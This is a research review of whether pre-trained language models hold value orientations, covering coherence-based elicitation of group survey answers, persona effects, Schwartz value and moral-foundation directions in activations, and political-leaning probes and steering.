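Base models pose an extra difficulty because instructions are a poor way to get them to adopt a perspective. In the 2023 study, Kovač and colleagues told 16 models to answer as a person who cares about certain values far more than others. They scored each model by its average rating of the requested values minus its average rating of the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.68, while the base model LLaMA 65B scored 0.09 at best. The low score may mean that LLaMA 65B lacks different perspectives, or only that it doesn't follow instructions.

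### Internal coherence maximization

Mahbub and colleagues had the base model infer a group's answers instead of giving it instructions, using a method called internal coherence maximization. This method searches for the set of answers in which each answer is easiest to predict from the others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* to get judgements from base models without any human answers to learn from, such as whether a solution to a maths problem is correct.

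The researcher starts with a list of survey questions and the name of a group, and gives a few of the questions random answers. The base model then reads all the answers except one and assigns a probability to the one left out. Doing this for every question in turn gives the score of the whole set:

score = α · Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other questions and answers) − (number of contradictions)

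Here *x*ᵢ is a question, *y*ᵢ is its current answer, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. It would be a contradiction, for example, to claim that most Brazilians give two incompatible answers to the same question. Without a penalty for contradictions, the search could score well by labelling every claim "true", which is very predictable but uninformative.

An invented example shows how the search works. Suppose the group is the congregation of a strict church, and the three questions are whether shops should close on Sundays, whether schools should hold prayers and whether the town should allow a casino. The probabilities in the table are also invented, and the score leaves out α and the contradictions.

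| Sunday closing | School prayers | Casino | Probability of each answer given the other two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | −3.44 |
| no | no | yes | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.67 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.32 |

The search starts from the random answers in the first row. It picks a question, replaces its answer with the one most probable under the base model given the other answers, and recomputes the score. If it picks Sunday closing first, that answer changes to "no", which gives the second row. Every answer there is already the most probable one given the other two, so nothing more changes. That set is coherent, but it describes a secular town. If the search picks school prayers first, that answer changes to "yes" (probability 0.6), then the casino answer changes to "no", which gives the third row. This row has the best score because the base model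 associates those answers with a strict church.

Simulated annealing reduces the risk of settling too early on a set like the second one. The search always accepts a change that raises the score. It accepts a change that lowers the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that decreases as the search goes on. For a drop of 1, that probability is 61 per cent when *T* is 2 and 14 per cent when *T* is 0.5. Mahbub and colleagues also repeated the search from several random starts and kept the set with the best score. Wen and colleagues found that it works well to start with about eight random answers and add the other questions one at a time. The search often got stuck when they started with random answers to every question.

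Mahbub and colleagues put the finished set in a prompt as examples, along with a description of the group and a new question, then had an instruct model answer it.

### Inferred answers compared with real ones

Mahbub and colleagues tried this on four datasets. GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions with the answers of 13 countries, and OpinionQA contains questions put to American Democrats, Republicans and Independents. Persona-Tailoring asks which of two replies a certain type of user would prefer, for instance one who wants brief facts or one who wants sympathy. It has more to do with manner than with values. In OvertonBench the model writes a free answer to a political question, and another language model rates from 0 to 5 how well it represents a political group. The main tests used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to infer the examples and the instruct version to answer:

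| Dataset | Examples inferred by the base model | Examples from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 71.7% correct | 71.2% correct |
| OpinionQA | 81.9% correct | 81.0% correct |
| Persona-Tailoring | 78.7% correct | 79.2% correct |
| OvertonBench | 4.29 out of 5 | 4.44 out of 5 |

Without examples, the instruct model was right 63.9 per cent of the time on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5 per cent on OpinionQA. The inferred examples therefore helped about as much as real survey results. On OvertonBench, they raised the rating for Republicans from 2.80 to 3.88 but raised the rating for Democrats only from 4.75 to 4.80, because the instruct model already represented Democrats well.

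The inferred examples had this effect even though many of them were wrong. For most countries, between 12 and 25 per cent of the inferred answers differed from the majority's. Mahbub and colleagues therefore built a control to find out what made the examples useful. They changed answers at random until the set was less coherent but had the same share of correct answers. If only accuracy mattered, this set would have worked equally well. It did worse on all four datasets, by what they describe as roughly eight points on each of the two survey sets. (Their detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA give the control 67.0 per cent, which is a gap of 4.7 points.)

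Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence matters more than the accuracy of individual answers. This would make sense if the instruct model uses the examples to infer what kind of people are in a group, because coherent errors suggest a recognisable outlook more clearly than scattered ones do. However, "coherent" here means predictable for Llama's base version, and the instruct version, which was built from that base, probably makes many of the same predictions. Some of the advantage may therefore come from examples that agree with what the instruct model would have predicted anyway. Giving one family of models examples inferred by another would help to separate these explanations.

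### Where the method failed

Despite the average gains, the inferred examples produced no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or American Independents on the two survey sets with Llama 3.1 70B, and they made the answers for Brazil worse. Independents did gain on OvertonBench, where their rating rose from 3.82 to 4.18. Model size also mattered. Mahbub and colleagues repeated the tests with five other models, and on GlobalOpinionQA the inferred examples gave most of them only half to two thirds of the improvement that real answers gave. With OLMo-3-7B, the inferred examples made the answers worse on three of the four datasets.

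The method can only find what the base model has already learned. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. No base model could know about this private preference, and the method did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows more generally that methods of this kind succeed when the pre-trained model's expectations closely approximate the source of the data. A base model trained on little writing by Nigerians will still give consistent answers when simulating a Nigerian, but those answers may reflect what foreigners write about Nigeria.

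A small amount of real data may correct this. Mahbub and colleagues found the questions on which the base model was least certain about Nigeria, fixed the answers to four of them to match the survey, and ran the search again. Accuracy rose by 33 points to 70 per cent. When they instead fixed the answers to four randomly chosen questions, accuracy was 42 per cent. Such a large effect from four answers suggests that the search can produce quite different sets of answers for the same country. The result came from a single random seed, though, so some of the effect may be luck.

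Independents pose a different problem, because the base model was surely trained on plenty of text about American politics. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods, including a related one that needs less computation, on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. When the task was to sort politicians' statements into true and false, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. A search for coherence tends to find the most conspicuous pattern in the material, which helps when the group is Republicans. But Independents disagree among themselves about much of what separates the parties, so that pattern doesn't fit them. This may be why, on OpinionQA, the base model's answers matched the majority about 90 per cent of the time for both parties but only 76 per cent for Independents.

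### What the base model contributed

Two models produced the percentages in the table above, so they don't measure what the base model can do by itself. The accuracy of the inferred answers is more direct evidence, because those came from the base model alone. It ranged from 72 per cent (Pakistan) to 89 per cent (Germany) across the 13 countries. But a model could get many answers right without knowing anything about the country. For example, it could guess that a person thinks women should have equal rights with men, because most people in most countries do.

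*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues that the accuracy of a simulated survey means little unless it is compared with that of simple predictors, such as one that always gives the most common answer to a question regardless of who is answering. Mahbub and colleagues report no such comparison. The difference between inferred and scrambled examples is still informative, but it is unclear how much of the accuracy for Jordan comes from anything specific to Jordan.

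The wording of the task also matters. The base model judged claims of the form "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as…", which ask for a fact about Brazilians that a political scientist could get right without sharing their opinions. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) call this estimation in *Emulate or Estimate?* and distinguish it from emulation, in which the model answers as one person and the researcher adds up many such answers. Mahbub and colleagues' survey tests are closer to estimation, but the idea that a base model holds several value orientations is mostly about emulation.

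Grief-Albert and colleagues tested emulation and estimation in three pairs of models, each a base model and the instruct model made from it. For emulation, they interviewed the models using 59 questions about the economy from an American survey. The models answered in their own words, speaking as Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and members of three other groups, and a language model then matched each answer to one of the survey's options. The base models' answers were closer to the groups' real answers than the instruct models' were in every comparison, while the instruct models were generally better at estimation. By one measure, however, the base models did better in only 11 of 21 cases than a guess that gives every option the same probability.

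### Are the answers artefacts of the prompt?

The sensitivity to context that Kovač and colleagues found suggests an objection to all these results. Perhaps a model has no orientations, and its answers are just whatever each prompt produces.

It is hard to maintain that the prompt alone determines a model's answers. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models in 625 scenarios. They compared the results on Schwartz's ten values with those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. Each model's answers mostly formed a tight cluster, although they should have been widely scattered if the prompt determined everything. These clusters lay in a narrow region outside the range of the human groups. Most models were further from the country they most resembled than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other.

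The models express these values when nobody has told them which group to speak for, and most of the models that Zhang and colleagues report on in detail are instruct models. They also compare three base models (Bloom 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) with their instruct versions, and in each case the base model's answers were more spread out. The study therefore shows some stability despite the variation in answers, but that stability may come from the Assistant character. It provides little evidence about whether a base model can answer for a particular group, such as Jordanians.

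A weaker form of the objection is that a persona has an effect, but the effect depends on the exact prompt. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested this on seven pairs of base and further-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed 57 persona attributes, such as age or willingness to take risks, one at a time and measured how much each change affected the probability of each of two answers. They compared each base model with its further-trained version to work out how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect.

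In some of the pairs, these figures helped to predict the effects on new questions, so the effects are not just noise. But when Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, in all six pairs they tested the old figures predicted the effects worse than newly fitted ones did. Replacing just the examples in the prompt often made the predictions only slightly worse.

Whether an attribute appeared alone or in a longer description mattered even more. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a trait into a long description of a person, its effect on the base models was only 2 to 10 per cent of what it was alone. They can't say whether the other traits counteracted it or whether its effect shrank just because the text was longer. Either way, this is a difficulty for anyone who wants to build up a value orientation by listing its parts, because describing a real person takes a long description.

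### Are the answers stereotypes?

A search for coherence would easily find stereotypes, because they are very coherent. Tests for stereotyping have to look at the differences between groups, since a caricature usually exaggerates those differences.

The base models reproduced the differences between groups fairly well in Grief-Albert and colleagues' interviews. For each pair of groups, the researchers compared the distance between the model's answers for the two groups with the distance between the real answers. The correlation for the base models was between 0.61 and 0.75, so groups that disagree more in reality mostly disagreed more in the model too. The differences were about 70 per cent as large as the real ones, which made the groups a little too similar. The instruct models exaggerated the differences to about twice their real size.

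Zhou and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They tested only whether a model gets the direction of a difference right, such as whether older people agree with a statement more than younger people do. Base models were right 54 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Two halves of the human respondents agreed with each other 95 per cent of the time. The choice of groups may explain part of the contrast with the interviews. Grief-Albert and colleagues' six groups include very liberal and very conservative people, and a great deal of text describes how these two groups disagree about the economy. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest a further test on subjects where opinion follows party lines less closely.

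Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, show how a model can come closer to a group's answers without representing the group any better. They had 23 models, 11 of them base models, rate texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy, with and without a description of the person whose view the model should take. People of known gender, age, race and education had already rated the same texts. In 10 of the 11 base models, the description brought the ratings closer to the group's real ones, although the average improvement was small (0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1). On average, the base models' ratings moved closer for every group, but in instruct models the description moved the ratings further from those of Black and Asian people and of women.

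Much of the base models' apparent success came from a general drop in their ratings. Without a description, they rated texts as more offensive than people do, and almost any description lowered their ratings, which brought them closer to nearly everybody. A shift that matched a group's difference from the average would show knowledge of that group. On offensiveness, the descriptions produced the same order as the real ratings, which were highest among Black people, followed by Asian and then white people. On politeness, they did not. Asian people rated the texts as less polite than average and Black people as more polite, but telling a base model that the rater was Asian raised its ratings more than telling it that the rater was Black.

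## Are values arranged in an orderly way inside a pre-trained model?

If a model's value orientations are positions on one map, the directions in its activations should be more similar for compatible values than for conflicting ones. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by comparing the directions of 20 values with Schwartz's circle. Most of their experiments used base models.

### From arguments to directions

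Nineteen of the 20 values come from a refined version of Schwartz's theory, which splits several of the ten basic values (power over people and power over resources count separately, for instance). The other value, objectivity, was added later. For each value, Abootorabi and colleagues assembled questions with two answers, one that expresses the value and one that is neutral towards it. Nearly all of the 26,428 examples began as arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them. The questions and the value-laden answers came from these arguments, and a language model wrote the neutral answers. The researchers checked 100 of the generated answers by hand and found 89 valid.

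They then took 200 examples per value and computed one direction for each value in a single layer of the model. The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on the neutral answers from the average on the value-laden ones. They also subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, which removes most of what the directions share. This matters because people wrote most of the value-laden answers and a machine wrote the neutral ones, so every direction probably contains some of the difference between human and machine prose.

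The theory predicts how similar any two of these directions should be:

predicted similarity = cos(*k* × 18°)

Here *k* is the number of steps between the two values, counted the shorter way round the circle, and 18° is a twentieth of a full turn. Caring for one's own group and concern for all people are one step apart, so their predicted similarity is cos 18°, or about 0.95. Achievement and the security of society are five steps apart, so they are at a right angle and their predicted similarity is 0. Freedom of thought and tradition are ten steps apart, on opposite sides of the circle, so their predicted similarity is −1.

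Twenty values make 190 pairs. Abootorabi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of each pair and computed the rank correlation with the predictions. It would be 1 if the pairs came in exactly the predicted order, from most to least similar, and about 0 if the order had nothing to do with the circle. These are the results for the base and instruct versions of Qwen3.5-9B:

| Source of the directions | Base | Instruct |
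|---|---|---|
| Raw activations on value-laden answers | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Difference in sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Rotating the activations towards the value | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moving the activations along a curved path | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Three methods that aim only at the model's output | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The base model's raw activations already show the circle faintly, and the contrast between value-laden and neutral answers shows it much more clearly. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, with 0.24 for raw activations and 0.50 for difference in means.

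The instruct version of Qwen scored lower with every method. Abootorabi and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training disturbs the arrangement of values, but they compared only one pair of models. Post-training evidently doesn't erase the arrangement, since *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found the circle among ten value directions in several other models, most of them instruct models.

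### Larger and newer models

Larger base models fit the circle better. With difference in means, the correlation in the Qwen3.5 family rises from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.34 at 2 billion, 0.41 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 9 billion. In Gemma 3 it rises from 0.13 at 1 billion to 0.41 at 12 billion. Among models of about the same size, newer ones tend to fit better. Qwen3.5-9B, with its 0.46, is ahead of Llama 3.1 8B (0.37), and both are ahead of the older Mistral 7B (0.32) and Falcon 7B (0.20). But general ability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B is far stronger than Qwen3.5-4B and scores slightly lower (0.38 against 0.41).

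The comparison between families is less reliable than the one between sizes. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.37 here and 0.50 in the comparison of methods, with the same model and method. Abootorabi and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy, which is nearly as large as the gap between Mistral and Qwen3.5. The improvement with size is more believable because it appears in three families, and in both Qwen families it also appears with a second method.

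### Steering one value and testing the rest

A model could arrange values neatly without that arrangement affecting what it writes. To test this, Abootorabi and colleagues steered the base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B towards one value at a time and measured the effect on each of the other 19, for 380 ordered pairs in total. In each test, the model chose between a value-laden and a neutral answer to questions not used to make the steering vector. If the model's behaviour follows the circle, steering towards achievement should make it choose power more often and concern for all people less often.

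The raw changes are hard to interpret because some vectors strongly affect every value and some values rise easily with any vector. Suppose that steering towards achievement raises the score for power by 6 points. If this vector raises the other values by 4 points on average, power rises by only 2 points more than they do. If power also tends to rise by 1 point more than other values whichever vector is used, only 1 point is specific to the pairing of achievement with power. The researchers made this correction for all 380 pairs and compared what was left with the circle.

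Vectors made from differences in activations produced the expected pattern, but vectors aimed only at the output did not. One measure groups pairs of values by their distance on the circle and scores how steadily the average effect falls from neighbours to opposites, with 1 for a perfectly steady fall. On Qwen, the four activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the three output-based methods between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the activation-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, while the output-based methods scored below zero, meaning they tended to help opposed values more than compatible ones.

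The reason is probably how the vectors are made. An output-based method adjusts a vector until the model favors the value-laden answer. Many different changes to the activations can have that effect, so the resulting vector may not resemble the way the model represents the value. Difference in means can produce only one vector, the average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer.

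On Qwen, the two kinds of vector raised their target values about equally well. Output-based methods made the model choose the intended value 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points more often, and activation-based methods 9.4 to 11.7 points. So a vector can change the model's answers about tradition even if it has little to do with tradition, and testing only the target value would not reveal this.

The comparison is less even on Llama, where the output-based methods gained only 6.0 to 7.5 points on their targets, against 17.6 to 19.9 for three of the activation-based ones. Their disorderly effects on other values might therefore reflect weak vectors. The remaining activation-based method, which moves the activations along a curved path, is evidence against this, because it gained only 6.6 points on its targets and its effects on other values still followed the circle.

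Abootorabi and colleagues also pooled results from the seven methods and two models to see what best predicts orderly transfer. Orderly transfer correlated at 0.84 with fit to the circle and at 0.78 with the gain on the target value. With only 14 data points, the difference between these correlations is too small to mean much, although it was wider on another of their measures.

The pattern also appears in GPT-4o's answers, though GPT-4o is an instruct model. According to *Value Portrait* (2025), steering the model towards power raised its score for achievement by 0.49 and lowered its score for universalism by 1.10.

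### How much does a correlation of 0.5 show?

Even in the best result, from sparse autoencoder features on the base version of Qwen, the circle accounts for only roughly a quarter of the variation in similarity between pairs of values. The ordinary linear correlation was also 0.51, which gives about 0.26 when squared. Directions for values in the same family were on average 0.40 more similar than directions for values in opposing groups, whereas on a perfect circle this gap would be well over 1. People's questionnaire answers also fit the circle only approximately, and without a human score on the same measure, we can't tell how far a correlation of about 0.5 falls short of the human pattern.

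The reported p-values, as small as 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, are too small because they come from standard tests that treat the 190 similarities as independent, when all of them are computed from only 20 vectors. Each vector contributes to 19 similarities, so one odd vector distorts all 19. A better test would shuffle the names of the 20 values thousands of times and count how often a shuffled order fits the circle as well as the real one. By a rough calculation, most shuffles would give correlations between −0.15 and 0.15. The correlations of 0.46 and 0.51 would almost certainly pass this test, but the 0.13 for the instruct model's raw activations might not. The test also couldn't distinguish a true circle from a few clumps of related values, since both would pass.

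A more serious worry is that the directions for two values may be similar partly because they came from similar texts. Crowdworkers could give an argument several labels, and they presumably gave labels such as "tradition" and "conformity" to many of the same arguments. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with as many single-label arguments as they could find, but these made up only about half of the new set. The correlation for difference in means fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama. The correlation for raw activations also fell, so they think the change of sample is partly responsible. The correlations might fall further if every argument had only one label.

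Other changes had little effect. Difference in means on the base version of Qwen scored 0.44 with entirely new examples and 0.46 after a language model had paraphrased every question and answer, so the circle probably does not come from particular words. But paraphrasing keeps the subject of an argument, so values could still end up close together because people defend them in debates about the same things. Running the same analysis on word counts would show how much of the circle is already present in the texts.

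### A check with moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory provides a second standard. Developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham with colleagues, it holds that moral judgement draws on distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. It groups these into "individualizing" foundations such as care, which protect individuals, and "binding" foundations such as loyalty, which hold groups together. The theory makes far fewer predictions than Schwartz's because it doesn't arrange the foundations in a circle or name opposites.

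Abootorabi and colleagues used a revised version of moral foundations theory that divides fairness into equality, an individualizing foundation, and proportionality (reward according to merit), a binding one. From 1,200 examples based on Reddit posts, they computed a direction for each of the six foundations in the same two models. With activation-based methods, foundations in the same family were more similar than foundations in different families, by 0.04 to 0.10. With output-based methods, the difference was between −0.03 and 0.03. This pattern agrees with the results for Schwartz's values, but six foundations can be divided into a pair and a group of four in only 15 ways, so even if the theory's division had fitted best, that would happen by chance one time in 15.

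Two other studies did not find the families. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied three OLMo base models. For each of six foundations, it trained a linear probe to tell moral sentences from neutral sentences matched in length, structure and topic. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for six unrelated concepts such as tense and grammatical number. The foundations are therefore distinct but have something in common, which may be morality or just emotional charge. The common part appeared early in training. The average similarity rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then declined slowly.

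The most consistent grouping in these models joined care with sanctity, which the theory places in different families. Reblitz-Richardson tested the two families by comparing the theory's division with every other way of splitting the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions in total, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10 and the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, as the paper acknowledges. The p-values in the smallest model ran from 0.40 to 0.80. This is weak evidence against the families, but the test accounts for the small number of directions, unlike the tests in the Schwartz study.

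The same paper shows how the choice of contrast can create similarity. The average similarity among the six unrelated concepts rose from 0.01 to 0.53 when they were all compared with one shared set of neutral sentences instead of each with its own matched set. Abootorabi and colleagues guarded against this kind of artefact by subtracting the average direction.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied more models, with seven base models and their instruct versions. They used short moral scenarios to make a direction for each of five moral foundations, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In every base model, each direction distinguished posts about its foundation from posts about ordinary social norms, though not sharply. In the best base model, a post about a foundation scored higher on that foundation's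 direction than a post about social norms roughly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The arrangement of the five foundations again differed from the theory's. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as the theory predicts, but fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, and sanctity stood apart in 12. The different treatment of fairness may explain part of the disagreement with Abootorabi and colleagues, since proportionality counts as binding in the revised theory. Yu and colleagues also point out that the two families don't hold consistently across cultures, which makes them a doubtful standard.

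The weaker circle in Qwen's instruct version may not be a general effect of post-training. Yu and colleagues found that post-training made all five moral foundations harder to distinguish in Qwen2.5 7B, but made care easier to distinguish in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity easier to distinguish in Mistral 7B.

### Do values influence one another as the theory expects?

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, used a different method and reached a less favourable conclusion. They examined which values change when another value changes, and whether a human theory could predict those changes. They tested small instruct models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, so the results don't apply directly to base models.

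Kang and colleagues gave the models questions about 17 values, including achievement, empathy and social cynicism. The models answered in 100 invented roles and once with no role. The researchers did this with each of 25 sparse autoencoder features turned up a hundredfold, which produced 2,525 sets of scores. A standard algorithm then drew a causal graph from the scores. The algorithm removes the link between two values if they are statistically independent once other values are taken into account, and it uses the pattern of remaining links to infer which value influences which.

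For comparison, Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a reference graph following Schwartz's theory. They then changed the models' values with new roles or with features, and counted how often other values changed. "Downstream" values are the ones that a graph predicts will change:

| Model and method | Model's own graph: downstream | Model's own graph: other values | Reference graph: downstream | Reference graph: other values |
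|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The models' own graphs were moderately useful for predicting which values would change. The reference graph was misleading, since the values it marked as downstream changed less often than the others in all four comparisons. Kang and colleagues conclude that values are structured differently in the models than in humans.

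This goes beyond the evidence, because the reference graph used no human answers. The graph reflects GPT-4o's interpretation of Schwartz's theory, which describes which values are compatible, not which cause which. Several of the 17 items, such as anxiety disorder and breadth of interest, aren't among Schwartz's values. The percentages also count any change, whether up or down, so they wouldn't show that a model follows Schwartz's circle when power rises and universalism falls. To show a difference from people, the researchers would need to draw a graph from people's answers to the same questions and test whether it predicts the models better.

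The study weakens the case for using the textbook circle to predict the side effects of steering a value. Even with a graph made from the model's own answers, around half of the values predicted to stay the same changed. That may be partly because a role or a feature often changes several values directly. On average, a role changed 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while a feature changed about 4 in either model.

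### A map without a traveller

Having an orderly arrangement of values is different from having several value orientations. A map that puts achievement next to power and opposite universalism describes how values relate to one another, and two people who prioritize different values could both agree with it. The directions in the Schwartz study separate answers that express a value from answers that don't, and the analysis never required a model to rank the values as a particular kind of person would.

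A model can also represent how values relate to one another and still lack consistent priorities among them. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) had instruction-tuned models choose between Schwartz's values in moral dilemmas and found circular preferences in nearly all the models. A model with circular preferences favours one value over a second and the second over a third, but the third over the first. This leaves no single ranking that could count as the model's own, although people with a settled outlook are not perfectly consistent either.

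Part of the explanation may be that the models were not prompted to answer as anyone in particular. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, found that correlations between values in a model's answers closely resembled the human ones with one way of prompting, but not with others. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) similarly reports the circular pattern in models prompted to hold particular values. In these experiments, the prompt sets a position and the model supplies the relations between values. The same relations could therefore serve many orientations. This fits Gilg and colleagues' finding that a direction in an instruct version of Gemma tracks what the current character favours, whoever the character is.

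The transfer test comes closer to showing this inside base models, because pushing a model towards one value moved its answers about others in a broadly compatible way. Yu and colleagues extended the idea across theories. When they steered their models along a contrast between moral foundations, answers to a Schwartz questionnaire and to a question about political ideology also moved as moral psychology predicts, with binding foundations going together with conservatism. They measured only the probability of each rating on a scale as the model's next token, which is little evidence of whether the same outlook would last through a page of argument.

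## Do political and cultural outlooks have directions of their own?

A political outlook combines opinions on many questions, so it resembles a value orientation more than a single value such as tradition does. Political scientists have also measured the outlooks of politicians, parties and countries, and researchers can compare a model's activations with those measurements. Most of these comparisons have been made on instruct models.

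### Lawmakers and news outlets

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three 7-billion-parameter instruct models (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna). They asked each model for a statement by a named politician and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They did this for 552 politicians, the president and everyone who sat in the 2019–2021 Congress.

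As the model processed each prompt, the researchers recorded the output of its attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each model has 1,024 heads. For every head, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. The score runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

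Kim and colleagues trained the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. In each model, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlation slightly, to between 0.86 and 0.89. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best head reached only about 0.15.

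Party membership alone could produce much of this correlation. If two parties of equal size don't overlap in their scores, a probe that detects each politician's party but orders the members within each party at random will get a correlation of 0.75. The probes did better, so they seem to detect some differences within the parties. Separate correlations for Democrats and Republicans would show how well they detect those differences.

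The prompts contained little besides a name, so the models might have learned facts about individual politicians rather than a general political scale. To check this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without further training, to prompts about 400 American news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political slant. This is good evidence that the models represent the leanings of politicians and news outlets in a similar way. But they could represent a reputation for conservatism rather than a set of conservative opinions.

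Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B, but they don't say whether they used the base version. The whole experiment would be easy to repeat on base models, since they only have to continue each prompt.

### Steering essays to the left and right

Kim and colleagues then added the probes' directions to the output of up to 96 heads while the models wrote about nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the political slant of the 1,134 essays. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings closely matched the average from ten people with mixed politics. Steering strength correlated with slant at 0.61 in Llama, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and weaker on free speech and trust in science.

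Steering can shift the essays' average rating without giving them a coherent outlook. In one example, Llama was steered to the right and wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they like, regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. The essay reads like the Assistant's usual answer with a conservative one added.

Essays about the ADVANCE Act, an American law that promotes nuclear energy, are more convincing evidence. Llama 2's pre-training data ended before the law existed, so the researchers put the facts in the prompt. The model supported the law whichever way they steered it, but its reasons changed. It wrote about the climate and marginalised communities when steered left and about dependence on Russia and China when steered right. A direction that only added conservative phrases about familiar controversies would probably not have changed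 the arguments in this way. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.48, though from only 21 essays.

### What else is in a partisan direction?

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used politicians' own words instead of their names, running 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe on layer 18 had an AUC of 0.945, meaning a random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one 94.5 per cent of the time. On held-out tweets, the figure was 93.5 per cent. The two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. A simple difference in means did much worse, with an AUC of 0.715.

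Tam takes this gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. But the trained probe is also a single direction, so explaining the gap doesn't require more than one. The gap may instead arise because tweets differ in many ways unrelated to party, which a difference in means doesn't filter out.

The same problem makes it hard to know what any political direction encodes. If activations are sums of concept directions *c*, the difference in means between two sets of texts is

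*d* = Δ₁ · *c*(viewpoint) + Δ₂ · *c*(topic) + Δ₃ · *c*(style) + …

Each Δ is the difference between the two sets' average amounts of that concept. The result is a pure viewpoint direction only if the sets match in everything else, and tweets by Republicans and Democrats don't. A trained probe has the same problem.

Tam's analysis of the direction suggests that it partly reflects topic. One of the features that contributed most to it responds to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. Another responds to Democratic tweets about voting rights. Tam reports no test on politicians or topics absent from the training data.

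For the steering experiment, Tam had the model complete 150 short prompts. Given "Medicare for All would", it praised the policy when steered left and called it "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Other examples went against the steering. When steered right, for instance, the model completed "Repealing Obamacare would" with a warning about costs for the sick and a list of medical charities that oppose repeal. It also attributed invented statements to real people. Tam gives no overall success rate, so it is unclear how typical these examples are.

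Steering also changed some answers that weren't about policy. When asked where to move, the model suggested Austin and Portland if steered left, and Oklahoma City and Tulsa if steered right. A general outlook would be expected to have this effect, but it could equally come from a stereotype of where each party's voters live. A better test would use value conflicts that neither party talks about.

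### One line or several?

American politics suits a single left–right direction, because opinions there on taxes, abortion and immigration tend to go together. Kim and colleagues also tested their Llama probes on 411 parties outside the United States, and the correlation fell to 0.53. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.92 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. Each national figure depends on only a few parties, but the four high correlations all come from mainly English-speaking countries, so the model may have less information about parties elsewhere.

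Another explanation is that "left" and "right" mean different things in different countries. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of France's National Front, which people usually describe as far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. Suppose we score parties from −1 (left) to +1 (right) on economic and national questions. A nationalist party with a generous welfare programme gets −1 on economic questions and +1 on national ones, and an internationalist free-market party gets the reverse. Both average 0, as does a party that is moderate on both, so a single left-right scale gives three very different outlooks the same score.

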